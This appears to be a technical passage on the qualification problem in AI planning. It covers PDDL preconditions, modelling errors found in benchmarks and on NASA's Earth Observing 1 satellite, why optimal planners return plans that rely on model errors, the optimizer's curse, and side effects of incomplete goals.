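Here $\mathrm{Poss}(a,s)$ means that action $a$ is possible in situation $s$, and $\mathrm{Ab}(\mathrm{running}(t),s)$ means that truck $t$ is, for some unusual reason, not in running order. The modeller can add known obstacles as separate rules, such as the rule that a flooded road is abnormal with respect to being passable. Circumscription minimizes the abnormal cases, so we conclude that the truck can drive unless the known facts imply an obstacle. If someone adds the fact that the road is flooded, this conclusion no longer follows, and the modeller doesn't have to rewrite the rule for driving.

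McCarthy admits that the rule seems to mean only that people can use a boat unless they can't, but in practice it suggests making a plan with the boat. A rule of this kind also allows for unexpected failures. Suppose the truck is at D, the road is there, and the truck still can't leave. Without the abnormality conditions, this observation would contradict the axiom, but with them it implies that something is wrong with the truck or the road. Thielscher shows how a modeller can rank such explanations by likelihood.

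However, the rule does not make obstacles less likely. McCarthy calls its conclusions conjectures because they are correct only if the reasoner has considered all the relevant facts. A cautious program might therefore look for more facts before carrying out the plan.

### Anomalous models

In 1987 Lifschitz found that minimising abnormality can give the wrong answer when one action creates an obstacle to another. In Thielscher's version of the problem, a robot with glue can move block A, or glue it to the table it stands on, unless something is abnormal. A glued block is abnormal with respect to being movable. The correct conclusion is that the robot can now either move A or glue it, but can't move it after gluing it.

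In the intended model, gluing succeeds and A is immovable afterwards, which is one abnormality. In an *anomalous model*, A is already immovable at the start for no reason. Gluing also requires a movable block, so it fails, and nothing needs to be abnormal afterwards. This model also contains exactly one abnormality, so both models are minimal, as in the Yale shooting problem. A broken gripper or unusable glue at the start gives further anomalous models.

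As a result, the robot can't conclude that it can move A now, even if it doesn't intend to use the glue. This is because the situation calculus has a term for the situation that would follow gluing, and an abnormality there counts as much as any other. Likewise, if the depot's model included an action for clamping a truck's wheels, nobody could use this method to prove that an unclamped truck can drive.

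Thielscher's solution treats abnormalities as fluents that actions can cause. Gluing A causes it to be immovable, and it stays that way until something frees it. The default assumption of normality applies only to abnormalities that no action has caused. Nothing has caused A to be immovable at the start, so it is movable by default, and all three expected conclusions follow. The method needs a solution to the frame problem, so that a glued block stays glued, and to the ramification problem, because being immovable is an indirect effect of gluing. *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem* (Kartha, 2001) instead uses a formalism based on circumscription to combine solutions to the frame and qualification problems.

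### Deriving obstacles from constraints

In *Reasoning About Action II* (1988), Ginsberg and Smith try to derive obstacles from general facts about the domain instead of listing them. One of their constraints is that two blocks can't be in the same place. To find out whether a robot can move a block, the program computes the result of the move, including all its indirect effects, without this constraint, and then checks whether the result violates it. If it does, the move is impossible.

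The constraint method handles cases that are awkward to write as preconditions. Suppose a rod joins blocks A and B, and the robot moves A to where B is now. A precondition that the destination must be vacant would forbid the move, even though B moves out of the way as A arrives. The constraint method permits the move, but correctly forbids it if a third block stands where B would have to go. A modeller who writes preconditions has to foresee each of these arrangements.

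The modeller still has to specify which constraints can block which actions. An engine can't run with a potato blocking its exhaust, but this constraint alone doesn't determine whether the potato stops the engine or the engine blows out the potato. Other preconditions, such as a bookcase being light enough for the robot to move, don't follow from any constraint in the model. Ginsberg and Smith think such cases are rare, because the modeller can add the constraint that heavy objects can't be moved. But to add it, the modeller has to think of weight, which someone who forgot the precondition failed to do. Ginsberg and Smith explicitly leave aside obstacles that the model's language can't express.

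Thielscher also objects that this problem is narrower than McCarthy's. A derived precondition must provably hold before the action, whereas McCarthy wanted people and programs to be able to assume without proof that the boat has no leak.

### Omitted conditions in PDDL

PDDL has no general exception for cases where something prevents an action. According to the original manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), an action without preconditions is always executable. The listed preconditions are therefore sufficient for an action to be executable. If the modeller leaves out fuel, the certificate for the eight-step delivery plan rests on an unstated assumption that the truck has enough fuel for all four drives. Adding "the tank is empty" to the initial state does not make the plan invalid, since no precondition refers to the tank.

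A modeller can imitate an abnormality condition with a negative precondition:

```
:precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to)
                   (not (disabled ?t)))
```

Under the closed-world assumption, the truck counts as working unless the initial state or an earlier action makes it disabled. The validator computes the states forwards, so anomalous models don't arise. If the modeller writes the condition positively, as `(roadworthy ?t)`, the truck can't drive until someone adds that fact to the initial state. The positive form suits conditions that someone must confirm before the truck leaves, while a negative precondition works for obstacles that people would normally hear about.

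### Four ways to handle a condition

For each condition that comes to mind, the modeller can include it as a precondition, add an action that establishes it, have someone check it before the action, or record it as an assumption.

A precondition is worth including if the model can track the condition and the condition either fails fairly often or has serious consequences when it fails. Ginsberg and Smith similarly advise keeping explicit preconditions for obstacles that are reasonably likely to occur, because checking them directly can be quicker than deriving them. Adding preconditions can increase the amount of search. For example, adding a fuel gauge with four levels to the delivery problem can turn its 48 reachable states into as many as 192. A condition that never changes, such as the width of a road, adds no states.

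If the crew can make a condition true, including an action that does so lets the planner solve the problem instead of failing. It also gives the planner more choices, and *Domain Knowledge for Planning* (Currie and Tate, 1990) notes that search comes from choices about how to achieve a goal. Currie and Tate's planner, O-Plan, reduced the search by assigning types to conditions. The PDDL manual has an optional annotation for the same purpose. A planner may add actions to make an "achievable" condition true, but it immediately rejects an action whose "filter" condition is false. The annotation is only advice to the planner and does not change which plans are valid.

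Checking beforehand suits conditions that change for reasons outside the model but are easy to observe. Classical PDDL has no sensing actions, so the crew has to make the check before planning and enter the result in the initial state, or use a planner that can produce plans with branches. Let $p$ be the probability that the condition fails, and $L$ the extra loss if the crew discovers this during the plan instead of beforehand. A check that costs $c$ and reduces the probability of such a surprise to $q$ is worthwhile if

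$$c < (p - q)L.$$

Suppose a road is closed on one drive in 200, and a wasted trip costs €400 more than a change of plan at the depot. If a phone call reduces the chance of an unexpected closure to one in 2,000, it saves €1.80 on average, so a call that costs 50 cents is worth making.

McCarthy doubted that probabilities solve the qualification problem, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they even think of sea monsters, let alone estimate their likelihood. This is a good objection to using probabilities for obstacles nobody has thought of, but a modeller can still use rough estimates for the conditions already under consideration.

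The last option is to record the condition as an assumption. This suits conditions that rarely fail, do little damage when they fail, or can't be observed in time. The table applies all four options to the `drive` action.

| Condition | Chance and cost of failure | Can the crew observe it? | Effect on search | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The load is within the truck's limit | Likely if packages are heavy; broken axle | Yes, from the package labels | Small | Include |
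| There is enough fuel | Certain to fail eventually; stranded truck | Yes, from the gauge | Moderate | Include, and add a refuelling action |
| The road is open | Occasional; wasted trip | Yes, from traffic reports | None if checked before planning | Check before leaving |
| The engine keeps running | Rare; stranded truck | Hardly | Little, but the planner has no useful information | Record as an assumption |
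| The tailpipe is clear | Very rare; short delay | Yes, but rarely worth the effort | Small | Record as an assumption |

The load limit matters even in the small delivery problem. If each package weighs 600 kg and the truck may carry 1,000 kg, the eight-step plan in the first section still works, because the truck never carries both packages at once. The variant that keeps P1 on board until the end exceeds the limit, because the truck carries 1,200 kg on the last drive. An overloaded truck can usually still set off, so the overload is what Thielscher calls a weak qualification, meaning that the action is possible but may not have its usual effects. The modeller can still forbid it with a precondition. If a failure is harmless, the modeller can use a conditional effect instead. In the PDDL manual's briefcase example, someone may try to put an object into a briefcase that is somewhere else,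 and the attempt has no effect.

Fuel needs an effect as well as a precondition, or the tank stays full forever:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - place ?f ?g - level)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to)
                     (fuel ?t ?f) (one-less ?g ?f))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))
               (fuel ?t ?g) (not (fuel ?t ?f))))
```

Suppose the tank holds three units, each drive uses one, and the only pump is at D. The original plan fails at its fourth drive, from B back to D. If the model includes a refuelling action, the planner can add a stop at the pump after unloading P1, which gives a valid nine-step plan.

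### The assumption list

The modeller can attach the recorded conditions to the certificate as an *assumption list*, with the steps that depend on each condition and the evidence for it. For the nine-step plan, the list could be:

- The road between D and A stays open during steps 1 and 3, and the road between D and B during steps 6 and 8. The traffic report at 7:00 showed no closures.
- The engine runs during all four drives. A mechanic serviced the truck last month.
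- The tailpipe is clear whenever the driver starts the engine. Nobody has checked.
- Nothing else prevents the truck from driving.

The certificate then proves that the plan reaches the goal *if* these assumptions hold and the actions otherwise behave as modelled. The road stays on the list despite the check at 7:00, because it could close at 8:00. A driver who knows that the bridge near B is about to close can reject the plan without reading any PDDL, and the crew can recheck some of the other assumptions during the plan. The last item is McCarthy's general exception in plain words, which no modeller can remove by adding more preconditions.

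### Too many preconditions

Turning every assumption into a precondition can rule out plans that would work. Suppose a cautious modeller makes `drive` require a full tank. The truck can leave D for A, but it arrives with two of its three units of fuel, and A has no pump, so the precondition blocks the return trip. The planner finds no plan, although the truck has twice the fuel it needs to get back.

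*A Reconsideration of Preconditions* argues for removing preconditions from action descriptions altogether. The planner would instead reason about the results of an action in the current situation and react when the action fails. That may suit a robot that can try again, but it is less suitable when a failure prevents another attempt, as when a truck breaks an axle.

Superfluous preconditions are easy to disprove. If the delivery records contain one trip in which a truck left A with a partly empty tank and arrived safely at D, a full tank isn't necessary. Missing preconditions can't be found in the same way from records of successful trips.

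## Errors found in benchmark and applied domain models

People who build and use planners have found missing preconditions and many other modelling errors, and some have published lists of them. In the preface to *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* (Fox, Goldberg and colleagues, 2005), the organisers write that, in their experience, most errors in planning systems are in the domain models, though they give no count.

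An error in an action model can stop the file from loading, rule out plans that would work, or allow plans that fail. A plan validator also has to load the model, so it exposes many of the errors that prevent loading. It exposes an error that rules out working plans only if someone gives it a plan known to work and it rejects that plan. It can't expose an error that allows failing plans, because it checks those plans against the same faulty model.

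### Errors that stop a file from loading

Sleath and Bercher (2023), in *Detecting AI Planning Modelling Mistakes*, compiled a catalogue of errors that a program could detect in a planning file. They separate syntactic errors, which break the rules of the language, from semantic ones, which are legal but suspicious. The syntactic errors in Sleath and Bercher's list are:

- giving a predicate the wrong number or type of arguments,
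- using a predicate or type that the file doesn't define,
- typing errors, such as an extra parenthesis or a variable without its question mark,
- defining the same thing twice,
- making two types subtypes of each other, directly or through other types,
- using a variable that is missing from the action's parameter list.

A program can detect all of these without any information about trucks, but some planners have let them through. In 2011 a user of Fast Downward, a widely used planner, asked its developers for clear error messages when a precondition or effect contains an undefined predicate. The request, *translator should loudly complain about invalid PDDL* (erez, 2011), later grew to include files with two actions of the same name. The developers marked it as resolved in March 2025.

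Such an error does much more harm if the planner accepts the file. Suppose the modeller of the delivery domain misspells the delete effect of `drive` as `(not (att ?t ?from))`. Driving then no longer deletes the truck's old location, so after a drive from D to A the truck is at both places. The planner can now deliver both packages in six steps instead of eight: drive from D to A, load P1, unload it at D, drive from D to B, load P2 and unload it at D. A validator that also tolerates undefined predicates will accept this plan. A misspelling in a positive precondition makes the action impossible, because the misspelt fact is always false. In a negative precondition such as `(not (disabled ?t))`, a misspelling makes the condition always true, so the planner will treat disabled trucks as usable.

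Competition benchmarks have had loading errors too. The organisers of the International Planning Competition (2014) published a list of corrections after people found bugs in the problem generators and domain models. They removed six tasks from the Barman domain, in which a robot mixes drinks, because the goals referred to undeclared objects. In the card game Thoughtful, "suit" was both a predicate and a type, so they renamed the type. They also added missing declarations of PDDL features to four domains. In at least one of these, Maintenance, the file already declared a broader feature that includes the missing one, but some planners seemed to need both.

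An earlier correction concerned plan costs. In *RE: example domains* (Minh, Richter and Refanidis, 2008), an exchange on the mailing list of the 2008 competition, Silvia Richter pointed out that an example problem with stacks of blocks didn't set the total cost to zero at the start. Ioannis Refanidis uploaded a corrected version the next day. The omission left plan costs without a defined starting value, but it didn't change which sequences of actions reach the goal.

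### Suspicious constructs in files that load

A planner can load a file that contains the kinds of semantic errors Sleath and Bercher describe, and may even produce plans from it. The table gives an example of each kind in the delivery domain.

| Error | PDDL fragment | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary effects: an action adds and deletes the same fact | In `drive`: `:effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?to)))` | The truck arrives but also stays where it was |
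| Unsatisfiable preconditions | In `unload`: `:precondition (and (at ?t ?x) (in ?p ?t) (at ?p ?x))` | Nobody can unload a package, because a package in a truck has no `at` fact |
| Unused element | In `load`: `:parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?x - place ?d - driver)`, with no other mention of `?d` | The crew can load the truck even if the driver is somewhere else |
| Redundant effect: an effect that never changes the state | In `load`: `:effect (and (in ?p ?t) (at ?p ?x))` | The package is in the truck and still at its old place, because the modeller forgot a `not` |
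| Predicate that never changes | In `drive`: `:precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to) (gate-open ?from))`, with no effect on `gate-open` anywhere | An open gate stays open forever |

Every fragment in the table is legal, and some similar ones are correct. For example, the predicate `road` also never changes, and it shouldn't. The correct `drive` action adds and deletes the same fact if `?from` and `?to` are the same place, but this does no harm because no road leads from a place to itself. A program can therefore only issue a warning, and someone who knows the depot has to decide whether the construct is a mistake. Unsatisfiable preconditions are also hard to detect in general. Some contradict themselves obviously, but detecting others requires checking whether any sequence of actions could make them true, which is as hard as planning itself.

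In the table, the unsatisfiable precondition removes every plan that delivers anything, but the other four fragments can allow negative plans. The first of those four allows the same six-step plan as the misspelt delete effect.

The warnings also miss closely related errors. Suppose the modeller adds an action that opens the gate but still forgets that the gate closes after each truck leaves. The predicate `gate-open` now appears in an effect, so the warning disappears although the dangerous omission remains. If the modeller never thought of the gate at all, the file contains no gate predicate to trigger a warning.

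Sleath and Bercher tested planning systems and modelling editors on 56 deliberately flawed domains. No tool detected all the errors, and no tool was strictly better than another, so a modeller has reason to use more than one. The results apply to particular versions of the tools, and Sleath and Bercher warn in the notes to their data, *Experimental Results for the PRICAI 2023 Paper* (Sleath and Bercher, 2023), that developers may have fixed some of the gaps since. They also moved some test cases from the syntactic group to the semantic one before publication, so the distinction between the two isn't always clear.

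A file without any of these errors can still describe the world incorrectly. *ALPSBench* (2026) similarly found that action models written by language models were mostly correct in syntax, but their plans rarely passed validation against the reference model.

### Errors that remove valid plans

The 2014 competition's generators also produced 15 unsolvable tasks in the Maintenance domain and three in Tetris, which the organisers removed. The competition's normal checks were unlikely to reveal such tasks. The organisers checked plans with VAL, according to *What you always wanted to know about the deterministic part* (Vallati, Chrpa and McCluskey, 2018), but an unsolvable task has no plan to check. A planner scores zero on any task it doesn't solve, so an unsolvable task produces the same scores as one that is too hard for every planner. The organisers also kept the domains secret until they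 had announced the results, which was fair to the competitors but prevented them from reporting errors earlier.

The organisers also corrected RTAM, a domain about responding to road traffic accidents. Its operator `move-in-city` required a predicate that the benchmark problems didn't define, so apparently no plan could use it. The organisers commented it out because no problem needed it. If the operator had been the only way to reach an accident, the mistake would have made the tasks unsolvable, and somebody would probably have noticed it sooner.

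Errors of this kind have also affected a working spacecraft. In 2003, NASA's Earth Observing 1 satellite began testing software for planning its own observations. The software has a planner, which schedules activities such as taking an image, and an executive, which turns each activity into commands and checks their preconditions again just before sending them. The planner and the executive have separate models of the satellite, each written in its own language instead of PDDL. NASA JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* describes several errors in these models.

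In July 2004 the satellite failed to start sending its images to a ground station. The executive's model required the transceiver's voltage and current to be at the right level before the transceiver was switched on. On the real satellite, these readings are valid only after it is on, so the precondition blocked the only action that could make it true. Operators started the transmission by hand. The images were not lost, because another precondition required them to reach the ground before the satellite erased them.

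*Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) explains why testing missed the error. The ground testbed had no transceiver, and its simulator always reported the voltage and current of a transceiver that was already on, so the impossible precondition was always met in the tests. The team removed the precondition from the model.

A second superfluous constraint led the planner to delete a scheduled contact in January 2005. The planner's model allowed the transceiver to change only from off to on or from on to off. When operators switched the transceiver on by hand during an unscheduled contact, the planner predicted that it would still be on at the next scheduled contact. The plan was to switch it on then, which the model didn't allow, so the planner deleted that contact. The operators switched the transceiver off at the end of their session, but the planner didn't put the contact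 back because its start was too close.

In PDDL, the corresponding mistake would be a `switch-on` action that requires the device to be off. This precondition rules out a harmless command, though it is natural to write because switching on a device that is already on is pointless. Here, the constraint led to a missed contact. The team removed it too, after concluding that this posed no risk to the satellite.

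### Errors that admit negative plans

The satellite's models also permitted plans that went wrong in orbit. In early flights, the command to start collecting data reached the instruments several seconds after the software issued it. An observation normally lasts about eight seconds, so a plan with perfect timing in the model could miss a large part of its target. The testbeds had no real instruments, and their simulator didn't reproduce the delay. The team measured the delay in flight and changed the executive's model so that the executive sent the command earlier. They also corrected the durations of the image-analysis programs, which they had guessed before the flight because the testbed had no real recorder to supply the data.

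In August 2004 the satellite stopped its recorder about two seconds before the instruments stopped collecting data. The executive's model contained the right precondition, that the instruments must have stopped first, but the planner had scheduled the two commands so close together that the executive checked the precondition using out-of-date information about the instruments. The team changed the planner's model so that the recorder would stop later. In a classical PDDL plan, each effect is complete before the next action starts, so a validator could not represent this failure.

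Another failure arose from a constraint that the team had knowingly left out of the planner's model. Each image on the recorder needs a unique file number. In December 2004 two consecutive images had the same number, so the satellite couldn't record the second one. NASA JPL classifies this as an operator error because people assigned the numbers by hand. But the model was also missing a precondition, so the planner accepted a plan that couldn't work. The planner would have needed an additional module to express the rule, and the team had left that module off the satellite to save memory and reduce risk. They solved the problem with a script on the ground that checks for duplicate numbers.

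Even a modeller who reads all the documentation can miss an effect. In November 2003 the satellite's recorder switched off near the end of an observation. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005), in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, report that the processor was running at 100% of capacity, compared with 80% in the ground tests. A routine memory check therefore got no processor time for more than eight seconds, which triggered a safety response that cut the recorder's power. The available documentation didn't mention this response, and the team found it only by reading the code. Since the memory check wasn't urgent, they made the satellite behave as the planner had assumed by changing the flight software to log an error instead of cutting the power.

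These errors remained even though spacecraft engineers reviewed the models and the team simulated more than six years of operations in the first six months of validation. Cichy and colleagues explain, in the volume organised by Fox and colleagues, that the simulator used for most of the tests compared the activities with the constraints in the planner's own model. A plan that violates a real constraint passes such a test if the constraint is missing from the model. The team also wrote a safety monitor without using the planner's or the executive's model. It could catch dangerous commands, but not a failure to contact the ground station, because that doesn't break a safety rule.

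Cichy and colleagues also give an example that shows the weakness of checks derived from the model. Their text and a comment in the planner's model state that the cover of the satellite's Hyperion camera must be open for a calibration, but the line below the comment requires it to be closed. The team generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's model, and the generated check in this example also requires a closed cover. The example doesn't make clear whether the comment or the requirement is wrong. The check's agreement with the model is no evidence that the requirement is right, because the check copied the requirement from the model.

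### Errors that slow the planner

Some errors leave the set of valid plans unchanged and only make it harder for the planner to find one. Vallati and Chrpa (2019) study these errors in *On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines* by imagining an attacker who wants to slow a planner down without arousing suspicion. They point out that careless modelling can produce the same changes.

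The simplest change is to add useless objects. Many planners start by *grounding* the problem, which means filling in the variables of each action in every possible way. In the delivery domain, each package adds three load actions and three unload actions, so 1,000 leftover packages from an old file add 6,000 actions. If these packages have no location and don't appear in the goal, no plan can use them. Most modern planners discard such actions before searching, but usually only after grounding them.

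Vallati and Chrpa also add useless actions to Gripper, a domain where a robot carries balls between rooms. One is a version of `drop` that requires the robot to be holding a ball that is already lying in the room. This can never be true, so planners can often discard the action early.

Another version of `drop` frees the gripper but lacks the effect that puts the ball in the room. The ball is then neither in a gripper nor in a room, and no other action can bring it back. If the goal requires every ball to be in some room, no valid plan contains this action. A planner may still try it many times during the search, because it is possible whenever the robot is holding a ball. Vallati and Chrpa tested five planners and found that such changes can slow them considerably. A validator can't reveal the problem, because every plan the planner finds is also valid in the original model.

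Whether this kind of error is harmless depends on the goal. If the goal is only to free the robot's gripper, making the ball vanish is a valid one-step plan. The same false action therefore slows the planner on one problem and produces a negative plan on another.

### Why the records give no error rate

People record only the errors they notice, and some are much easier to notice than others. People notice immediately when a file doesn't load. An unnecessary precondition may go unnoticed for years if the planner can always find another plan, and a missing precondition goes unnoticed until the omitted condition fails. Errors that leave the planner with no plan are therefore likely to be overrepresented in the records.

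Competition benchmarks are especially unlikely to reveal negative plans, because nobody carries the plans out. None of the corrections to the 2014 benchmarks added a forgotten precondition or effect. Many benchmarks also don't try to match reality closely. The organisers of the 2004 competition, for example, based domains on airport ground traffic and oil pipelines but had to simplify them, often drastically. A detail missing from such a domain may have been left out deliberately or by mistake, and the benchmark alone doesn't show which.

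The Earth Observing 1 team carried out its plans, and by July 2005 it had recorded about 25 anomalies over 22 months, four of which led to lost images. NASA JPL calls modelling errors the most common type, but it lists only 14 anomalies in detail and attributes six to software, five to modelling and three to operators. The classification is also debatable, because two of the listed modelling errors were problems that the team fixed by changing the scheduling algorithm. In the first, in February 2005, the planner tried to resolve a conflict between two overlapping observations and left the satellite in a state that ruled out later ones, so 11 images were lost. In the second, in June, a similar conflict left the instrument covers open until the executive closed them, as its model required before the satellite could turn.

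Even a complete list of anomalies wouldn't give the number of errors in the model, because a wrong constraint can disrupt many plans, or none if no plan depends on it. The number of anomalies also depends on how the team uses the system. On Earth Observing 1, anomalies were generally more frequent after new software releases.

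## Why planners make use of errors in their models

An error in the domain model does harm only if the planner returns a plan that relies on it. Most planners favor plans with a low cost, which is either the number of actions or the sum of their individual costs. An error that makes an impossible shortcut look possible also makes some plans appear to have a lower cost, so the planner tends to return one of those plans, even though no part of it looks for errors.

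### A truck in several places at once

Suppose the modeller of the delivery domain forgets the delete effect of `drive`:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (at ?t ?to))
```

As with the misspelt delete effect in the previous section, the truck is still at every place it has visited, so six actions are enough instead of eight. The following plan is valid in this model.

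| Step | Action | Truck's location in the faulty model | Truck's location in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drive T from D to A | D and A | A |
| 2 | load P1 at A | D and A | A |
| 3 | drive T from D to B | D, A and B | A; the action is impossible |
| 4 | load P2 at B | D, A and B | |
| 5 | unload P1 at D | D, A and B | |
| 6 | unload P2 at D | D, A and B | |

The plan leaves out both return trips to the depot. In the world it fails at the third action, because the truck is at A and so can't drive from D. The faulty model has 20 plans of this length, since the drive, load and unload for P1 can interleave with those for P2 in any way. All 20 fail by their third action in the world.

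The correct eight-action plan is still valid in the faulty model, but most planners could never output it. Driving from A back to D changes nothing in the model, because the truck is already listed as being at D. Search programs normally discard an action that leads to a state they have already seen, so they discard every return to the depot. Since every plan that works needs such a return, these planners will produce only plans that fail, even if they don't minimize cost.

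### The relaxation argument

The truck example is a case of a general rule about models that are too permissive. Let $M$ be a correct model and $M'$ a faulty one with the same initial state and goal. For every action $a$, suppose that

$$\mathrm{pre}'(a) \subseteq \mathrm{pre}(a), \quad \mathrm{del}'(a) \subseteq \mathrm{del}(a), \quad \mathrm{add}'(a) \supseteq \mathrm{add}(a).$$

So the faulty model may lack some preconditions and delete effects, and may have extra add effects. Suppose also that no precondition or goal requires a fact to be false. Then every plan that is valid in $M$ is also valid in $M'$.

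To prove this, take a plan $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that is valid in $M$. Let $s_0, \dots, s_n$ be its states in $M$ and $s'_0, \dots, s'_n$ its states in $M'$. We show that $s_i \subseteq s'_i$ at every step. The two initial states are equal. If $s_{i-1} \subseteq s'_{i-1}$, then

$$\mathrm{pre}'(a_i) \subseteq \mathrm{pre}(a_i) \subseteq s_{i-1} \subseteq s'_{i-1},$$

so the action is possible in $M'$ too. Afterwards,

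$$s_i = (s_{i-1} \setminus \mathrm{del}(a_i)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a_i) \subseteq (s'_{i-1} \setminus \mathrm{del}'(a_i)) \cup \mathrm{add}'(a_i) = s'_i.$$

At the end, $G \subseteq s_n \subseteq s'_n$, so the plan reaches the goal in $M'$ as well.

Let $C$ be the minimum plan cost in the correct model and $C'$ the minimum in the faulty one, with the same action costs in both. Every plan that is valid in the correct model is also valid in the faulty one, so $C' \leq C$. If $C' < C$, every optimal plan of the faulty model is invalid in the correct one, because it costs less than any valid plan there. An optimal planner is then certain to return a negative plan. The same is true if the correct model has no plan, since we can treat $C$ as infinite.

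If $C' = C$, the argument doesn't determine which plan the planner returns. Suppose the modeller forgot the load limit in the example with the 600 kg packages and the truck that may carry 1,000 kg. The delivery problem then has six optimal plans, each with eight actions. In two of them, the truck unloads the first package before fetching the second, and in the other four it carries both at once. The missing precondition doesn't shorten the optimal plan, but a planner that picks one of the six at random will overload the truck two times in three.

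Planning researchers also make this kind of error on purpose. Many planners estimate how far a state is from the goal by solving a *relaxed* problem, which has no delete effects, and using the length of that solution. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2005) reports that 12 of the 13 planners that entered the 2004 competition without guaranteeing optimal plans relied on such estimates. These planners still build the plan itself with all the delete effects, so the relaxation only affects the order of the search. If a modeller forgets a delete effect, however, the planner builds its plan for a partly relaxed problem instead of the real one.

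Hoffmann adds that ignoring delete effects makes a problem easier only if its conditions contain no negation. Suppose locking the depot requires the truck to be away, `(not (at ?t D))`. In the faulty model the truck never leaves D, so the planner finds no way to lock the depot. The missing delete effect that allowed false deliveries also rules out a plan that would work.

*Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) gives some evidence from PDDL that a language model wrote for household tasks. When plans failed in simulation because of the action descriptions, the paper attributes most of the failures to missing or wrong preconditions or effects. For example, an action for putting an object down might not require the robot to be holding it. A planner can then shorten its plan by never picking the object up. Successful runs contained such errors too, but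 their plans happened not to depend on them.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the plan that looks best in the model also causes trouble when the model's errors are as likely to make a plan look worse as better. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that, for decisions in general, someone who always chooses the option with the best estimate will on average be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average.

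Here is the argument for the costs of plans, adapted from a proof in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let $c_i$ be the true cost of plan $i$ and $\hat c_i$ an unbiased estimate of it. The planner picks the plan $k$ with the lowest estimate, while plan $j$ is truly the cheapest. Then

$$c_k - \hat c_k \;\geq\; c_j - \hat c_k \;\geq\; c_j - \hat c_j.$$

The first inequality holds because no plan has a lower true cost than $j$, and the second because no estimate is lower than $\hat c_k$. The right-hand side is zero on average because the estimate for $j$ is unbiased. So the chosen plan's true cost is on average at least as high as its estimate, and usually higher.

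The size of the gap depends on how many plans compete. If all the plans are equally good and their estimation errors are independent and normally distributed, the average gap is 0.85 standard deviations for three plans and 1.54 for ten. For larger numbers, Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives a formula for the average distance between the largest and smallest of $n$ such errors. Half of that distance is

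$$n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ the probability of a value below $x$. For $n = 100$ this is about 2.5. Imagine 100 routes that all take 60 minutes, with estimates that are typically off by five minutes. The fastest-looking route has an average estimate of about 47.5 minutes, so the driver arrives 12.5 minutes later than planned. With 1,000 routes the gap rises only to about 3.2 standard deviations, or 16 minutes.

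Real differences between the options reduce the gap. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. The original paper overstated this reduction, giving a disappointment of 0.22, because of a simulation mistake that Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

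Shared errors also reduce the gap. Suppose two equally good routes each have a time estimate that is equally likely to be ten minutes too high or too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too low 75% of the time, and the chosen route's estimate is five minutes too low on average. If both routes depend on the same uncertain bridge and always have the same error, the average gap is zero. Plans from one domain model use many of the same actions, so 100 plans will rarely have 100 independent errors, and a predicted gap of 2.5 standard deviations will usually be too high.

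Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand. For example, suppose the true times of the routes are normally distributed around 60 minutes, and the estimates are normally distributed around the true times with the same spread. An estimate of 48 minutes should then become 54. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, and for many domain models nobody has them.

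An underestimated driving time usually makes a plan late, while a missing delete effect can make it impossible to carry out. In both cases, though, the errors in the chosen plan don't represent the errors in the model as a whole. Even if a modeller overestimates as many action costs as they underestimate, the plans will still rely mostly on the underestimates.

### A wrong model or an incomplete goal

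A plan can also go wrong when the model is accurate. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, define a *side effect* as any change a plan causes in the real world that the goal does not explicitly prescribe. In their example, a robot truck leaks oil wherever it drives, and the oil blocks the way for a beaver and a raccoon. The model correctly describes the oil and its effects, but the goal is only for the truck to reach a factory, so the shortest plan is to drive straight there. Cleaning up a few patches of oil would let the animals pass, but it would take extra actions that don't help reach the goal.

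The relaxation argument also applies to incomplete goals. Let $G$ be everything the user wants and $G' \subseteq G$ the part they wrote down. Every plan that achieves $G$ also achieves $G'$, so the optimal plan cost for $G'$ is no higher than for $G$. If it is lower, every optimal plan for $G'$ fails to achieve something the user left out. This version doesn't need the restriction to positive conditions, because the model, and therefore the set of states, is the same for both goals.

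Klassen and colleagues expect incomplete goals to become more common as programs learn planning models from data. A modeller who writes the model and the goal together knows all the fluents, and usually includes only those that matter for the task. Someone who uses a learned model may not know that it has a fluent for oil, or how small an object must be for the predicate `small` to apply. Untrained users may also expect the planner to fill gaps in the goal with common sense. Their position paper gives reasons for the prediction but no measurements.

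Learned models may also help if they include fluents that a modeller would have left out. Once the oil is in the model, a planner can look for the plan that changes the fewest fluents, or one that leaves other agents able to reach their goals. The first method treats harmless changes the same as harmful ones. The second requires someone to supply the other agents' goals, which the researchers wrote by hand in their experiments. A planner could also ask users which changes are acceptable.

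Comparing the state the model predicted with what actually happened shows whether the model or the goal was at fault. The table gives three versions of the oil example.

| Model | Goal | Outcome | What needs correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has fluents for oil, and `drive` spills it | Truck at the factory | As predicted, but the animals can't pass | The goal |
| Has fluents for oil, but `drive` doesn't spill it | Truck at the factory, paths clean | The prediction of clean paths is wrong | The effects of `drive` |
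| Has no fluents for oil | Truck at the factory | As predicted for every fluent, but the animals can't pass | The fluents first, then `drive` and the goal |

In the second row, the user asked for clean paths, and the certificate proved that the plan leaves them clean, but only according to an incorrect model of the action. A more careful goal won't help until someone corrects that model. In the first row, `drive` is already accurate, so the user needs a more careful goal instead.

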